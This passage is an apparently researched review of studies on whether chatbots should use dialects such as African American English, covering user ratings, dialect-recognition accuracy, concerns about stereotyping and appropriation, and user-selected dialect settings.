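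Revision looks more promising for faults that a model can check against a record. *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue* (Li and Wu, 2026) describes a system that searches a character's test conversations for errors, such as a forgotten quarrel. It then changes the character's memories or instructions and keeps the changes that work in new scenes. In conversations of 100 rounds, the share of bad replies fell from 14.0 to 4.9 percent. People who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the repaired one 294 times and the original 119 times, with 187 ties. This was a company's internal test, and it counted contradictions, repetition and similar faults rather than errors of dialect or period.

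Many of the shopkeeper's mistakes can be checked. A model can look up the verb form that goes with "thou" and the decade in which doctors began to use antibiotics. In Ahn and colleagues' tests, characters revealed far less about their own future when the model had to date each question before answering. It is harder to check whether a Londoner would have said "'tis" three times in quick succession, because the answer depends on how often real speakers used it.

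A proper test of revision would have native speakers compare unlabelled versions of the same AAE passage: the model's first draft, its revision after criticism, and a fresh attempt without criticism. The fresh attempt is needed because a model's answers vary, so a second try may be better by chance.

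## Do people want a chatbot to speak their dialect?

A chatbot could get every rule of a dialect right and still annoy the people who speak it, depending on what they want from it. Sometimes they only want it to understand them. Oh and colleagues give the example of a British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants in a medium. The user wants underwear, but a model that interprets the request as American English will buy trousers. The model could buy the right item without using British English in its reply.

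Answering in the user's dialect unasked is a decision about how to address them. People also adjust their speech to the person they are talking to, but Kou and colleagues cite research in which speakers mostly adjust towards the variety with the higher status. A chatbot that moves from standard English towards a stigmatised dialect does the opposite, which may be one reason it can sound odd. Performing a dialect on request, as when a novelist asks for a character from Glasgow, is different because the user has asked for an imitation.

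### Tools that miss AAE and tools that imitate it

For *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT. Many of their complaints were that the tools didn't understand them. Autocorrect changed the slang in their messages to friends, and word processors underlined their names in red. One participant said that such corrections make people feel "we don't know how to talk properly".

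The researchers also had each participant spend three minutes writing gossip to a best friend, then asked ChatGPT to continue the message in the same tone and vernacular. One message, about a rapper who had supposedly died, has playful spellings such as "THEEEEENNNNNN" but no "ain't". ChatGPT's continuation has "ain't" three times, as well as "the 411" and "stay woke".

One participant gave ChatGPT's attempt at AAE an "A for effort". Another called it "almost disrespectful" and said it reminded her of 1970s films with Black characters. She still thought a chatbot should perhaps use AAE if it could avoid stereotypes. Two others wanted it to use AAE, while some felt the dialect should stay within Black communities. Several valued the tools' standard English for work emails. Most of the 13 participants were graduates under 35, and the lead researcher recruited some of them through personal networks,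 so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common each opinion is.

### More dialect, lower ratings

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) varied how much African American English (AAE) a chatbot used and kept the content the same. They took 100 ready-made conversations, 20 each from customer assistance, shopping, healthcare, education and companionship. Three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, rewrote the chatbot's side in AAE at low, medium and high strength. Another version used Standard American English. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it often then rated the results on five-point scales.

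The standard version scored best on every quality, with particularly large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role, such as doctor or teacher. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE rose. The low and medium versions were rated about as inoffensive as the standard one, but the high version was rated less so.

The high version differed from the others mainly in its spelling. It averaged more than three spelling changes per turn to show pronunciation, so raters may have been reacting to an exaggerated written accent as much as to AAE grammar. The models were also supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters said most sounded like a young man.

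Finch and colleagues also converted only the chatbot's turns, so a user who wrote in standard English got answers in AAE. Many AAE speakers would use more standard English with someone who writes that way. The ratings therefore don't show how people would react if they wrote in AAE and the chatbot answered in AAE too.

The results changed when the chatbot spoke aloud. Eight students listened to synthetic voices, one of them modelled on a recording of an African American speaker. That voice did best when it read Standard American English, beating a standard American voice reading the same words on ease of communication, similarity to the listener and how much the listener wanted to engage with it. With a little African American English (AAE) in the wording, it still beat the standard voice for warmth, but with a lot of AAE it did worse on most qualities. The gains were modest and the group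 was tiny, but these listeners evidently didn't mind a chatbot that sounded Black.

### Where speakers would accept it

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they wanted language tools to use in particular situations, since a customer-service bot and a message to a friend call for different language. The situations included work and personal assistants, a customer-service bot, an on-screen teacher, and tools that complete emails or text messages. For each, respondents could choose Standard American English, AAE, automatic matching, a switch they controlled, or no preference.

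Respondents most often chose Standard American English or the switch. They preferred the standard for emails and formal settings, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They accepted automatic matching more readily in text messages than elsewhere. That makes sense, because a tool that completes a message is writing as the user, and a friend would notice if the style changed. A chatbot replies in its own voice, so the user has less reason to want it to match.

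### Features to understand and features to use

Oh and colleagues made a similar distinction in their data for training and testing models, which covers nine national varieties of English: American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish. For grammar, they started from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, a catalogue of 235 features across 77 varieties. Linguists and other native speakers rated how common each feature was in their country, then marked whether a model should use it.

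The two answers often differed. Every annotator said that people commonly use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model shouldn't. For some varieties, they thought models should avoid up to 90 percent of the catalogued features.

The researchers used these judgments to write two versions of each reply. The fuller version includes the dialect features that users produce, while the restrained one keeps to those judged suitable for a model. In an Australian example about finding food on a road trip, the fuller version uses "youse" for "you" and calls roadside restaurants "your most best bet". The restrained version drops both but keeps "chockers car parks" (full car parks).

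Native speakers of six varieties then compared 100 pairs of replies and chose the one that better showed how a model should respond.

| Variety | Preferred the restrained version | Preferred the fuller version | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Nigerian | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Philippine | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| Australian | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Scottish | 74% | 4% | 22% |
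| Indian | 53% | 6% | 41% |

On average, they preferred the restrained version in 80.65 percent of pairs and the fuller one in 4.23 percent. Both versions contained local words and spellings, and plain American English wasn't an option, so the result doesn't show that they wanted standard English.

The instructions may also have influenced the results. The instructions for rating Nigerian grammar told annotators that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner", which many people take to mean standard grammar. The preference test repeated an earlier procedure whose instructions said that a model generally shouldn't use informal or nonstandard constructions. The 90 percent figure therefore partly reflects the researchers' existing view of how an assistant should sound.

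A model that adapts its replies automatically must first recognise the user's dialect. Even Claude Opus 4.1 did so only about 70 percent of the time in the researchers' tests. The much smaller Qwen3 8B was right about a third of the time, and Qwen3 235B misidentified 69 percent of the Canadian conversations as American.

Further training on the researchers' own data raised Qwen3 8B's score on the shortest conversations from about 30 to 90 percent. Its score on real texts from six countries rose less, from 38.9 to 58.3 percent, so some of what the model had learned evidently applied only to the artificial conversations.

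### Is the problem the machine or the bad dialect?

People may dislike a chatbot's AAE because it is inaccurate or because they don't want to hear AAE from a machine at all, and a better model would solve only the first problem. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) come closer than most to separating the two reasons, because they screened the dialect before anyone rated the chatbot.

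The researchers had GPT-4 translate short, friendly phrases into African American English (AAE) and kept ten that at least four out of five people identified as AAE. Then 498 AAE speakers watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One agent offered help in AAE for one video, and another offered help in Standard American English for the other. Participants couldn't see the actual answers, so they had to decide from the wording alone whether to accept the help.

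The roughly 400 participants who recognised the dialect accepted help from the standard agent slightly more often than from the AAE agent (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it more (by 0.19). They also found it more satisfying and less frustrating. One participant said that the AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. But some enjoyed the dialect, including one who said the answers "felt more like me talking".

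A parallel experiment with 487 speakers of Queer slang had a different result. They trusted the agent that used slang about as much as the one that didn't. They felt more of a personal presence from the slang-using agent, but it also frustrated them more. The researchers point out that many people learn AAE at home as children, while people usually learn Queer slang later.

The screening can't fully settle the question. The five checkers had to say which variety a phrase belonged to, but not whether they would use it themselves, and even a caricature is easy to identify. The participants also had to answer questions in standard English while the agent used AAE, which may have felt unnatural.

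In a separate test by Sandoval and colleagues, 228 Black Americans judged continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models, from 2023 and 2024, had a few real examples to follow and instructions to use AAE. Raters used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Author of the continuation | Interviews: has AAE features | Interviews: mocks Black speech | Tweets: has AAE features | Tweets: mocks Black speech |
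|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.66 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human texts. Raters mostly disagreed that it was mocking, and only Llama's tweets scored significantly worse than the human ones on this measure. But the models' texts also seemed to contain more AAE than the human ones, which could be a sign of exaggeration, as the researchers partly acknowledge. One Mixtral answer that a rater found strongly mocking included the words "education wuz always important tuh me". The "wuz" is eye dialect, which changes the spelling but not the pronunciation.

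Raters also said whether the text would offend them if a chatbot had said it. The continuations actually spoken by people scored −0.78 for the AAE interviews and −1.48 for radio interviews in Standard American English. On average, neither would have offended the raters, but they were less sure about the AAE. Bad imitation can't explain that difference, since none of these continuations were imitations.

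That is some evidence of unease about AAE from a machine, but there are other possible explanations for the result. The radio interviews covered different subjects, and raters also found the genuine AAE more mocking than the radio speech, so some may have mistaken real speakers for parodies. The difference in offence was not statistically significant for the tweets.

None of these studies fully separates the two objections. A better experiment would use replies written by AAE speakers and by a model, and tell half the readers of each that a chatbot wrote them and half that a person did. If readers disliked the AAE speakers' replies only when they thought a chatbot had written them, improving the model's grammar wouldn't help. Haverals and Martin switched the stated author in this way for literary styles, but asked which version fitted the style, not whether it was offensive.

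### Recognition, appropriation or choice

Sandoval and colleagues argue that using AAE in popular products would represent and serve Black Americans better, and that these benefits outweigh the risk of some offensive replies. One participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* expected dialect replies to make the technology "more inclusive for a broader range of users".

Others see imitation as mockery, or as taking something that belongs to a community. *Should AI Mimic People?* links its participants' protectiveness to a history of research institutions extracting knowledge from Black and Native communities, and argues that users must be able to refuse such features. *Not Like Us, Hunty* adds that speaking a dialect can be a way of claiming to belong to a group, which a language model can't honestly do. If that is the objection, a more accurate imitation could be worse, because it would make the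 false claim more convincing.

Letting users choose the dialect avoids some of this conflict and is technically feasible. Kou and colleagues found that a small model rarely used AAE features by default but could produce many of them on request. They leave it to speakers of each variety to decide how a model should reply. But the settings offered can imply that some dialects rank above others. One participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* proposed a writer's mode and an academic mode, then withdrew the idea because linking standard English with "academic" would still exclude people. Developers must also set a default for users who don't choose.

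*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that always answering in the standard variety reinforces the belief that some ways of communicating are correct or superior. When chatbots also work less well in other varieties, speakers have a practical reason to give up their own dialect with a chatbot. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) makes a related argument but allows that AI can sometimes challenge the belief that some varieties are better than others.

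Finch and colleagues suspect that their raters preferred standard English partly because technology has nearly always used it. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, one participant thought the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English", a belief that critics of the standard want to change. But a preference can be sincere even if it comes from an unfair ranking of dialects. A developer who ignored that preference would be imposing AAE on people who had said they didn't want it. None of the rating studies followed users long enough to show whether constant replies in the standard language lower their opinion of their own dialect.

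Many of the complaints in *Should AI Mimic People?* were about corrections and misunderstandings. A tool could do much better simply by recognising people's names and leaving their slang alone, which few people would see as appropriation.

The case for letting users choose a dialect is weaker when they don't speak it. A user who asks a chatbot to play a Jamaican shopkeeper or a Black teenager may be an outsider, and the people whose speech it imitates have no say. Speakers in these studies were asked how a chatbot should talk to them or write for them, but not how they feel when a stranger requests their dialect for a story or a joke.
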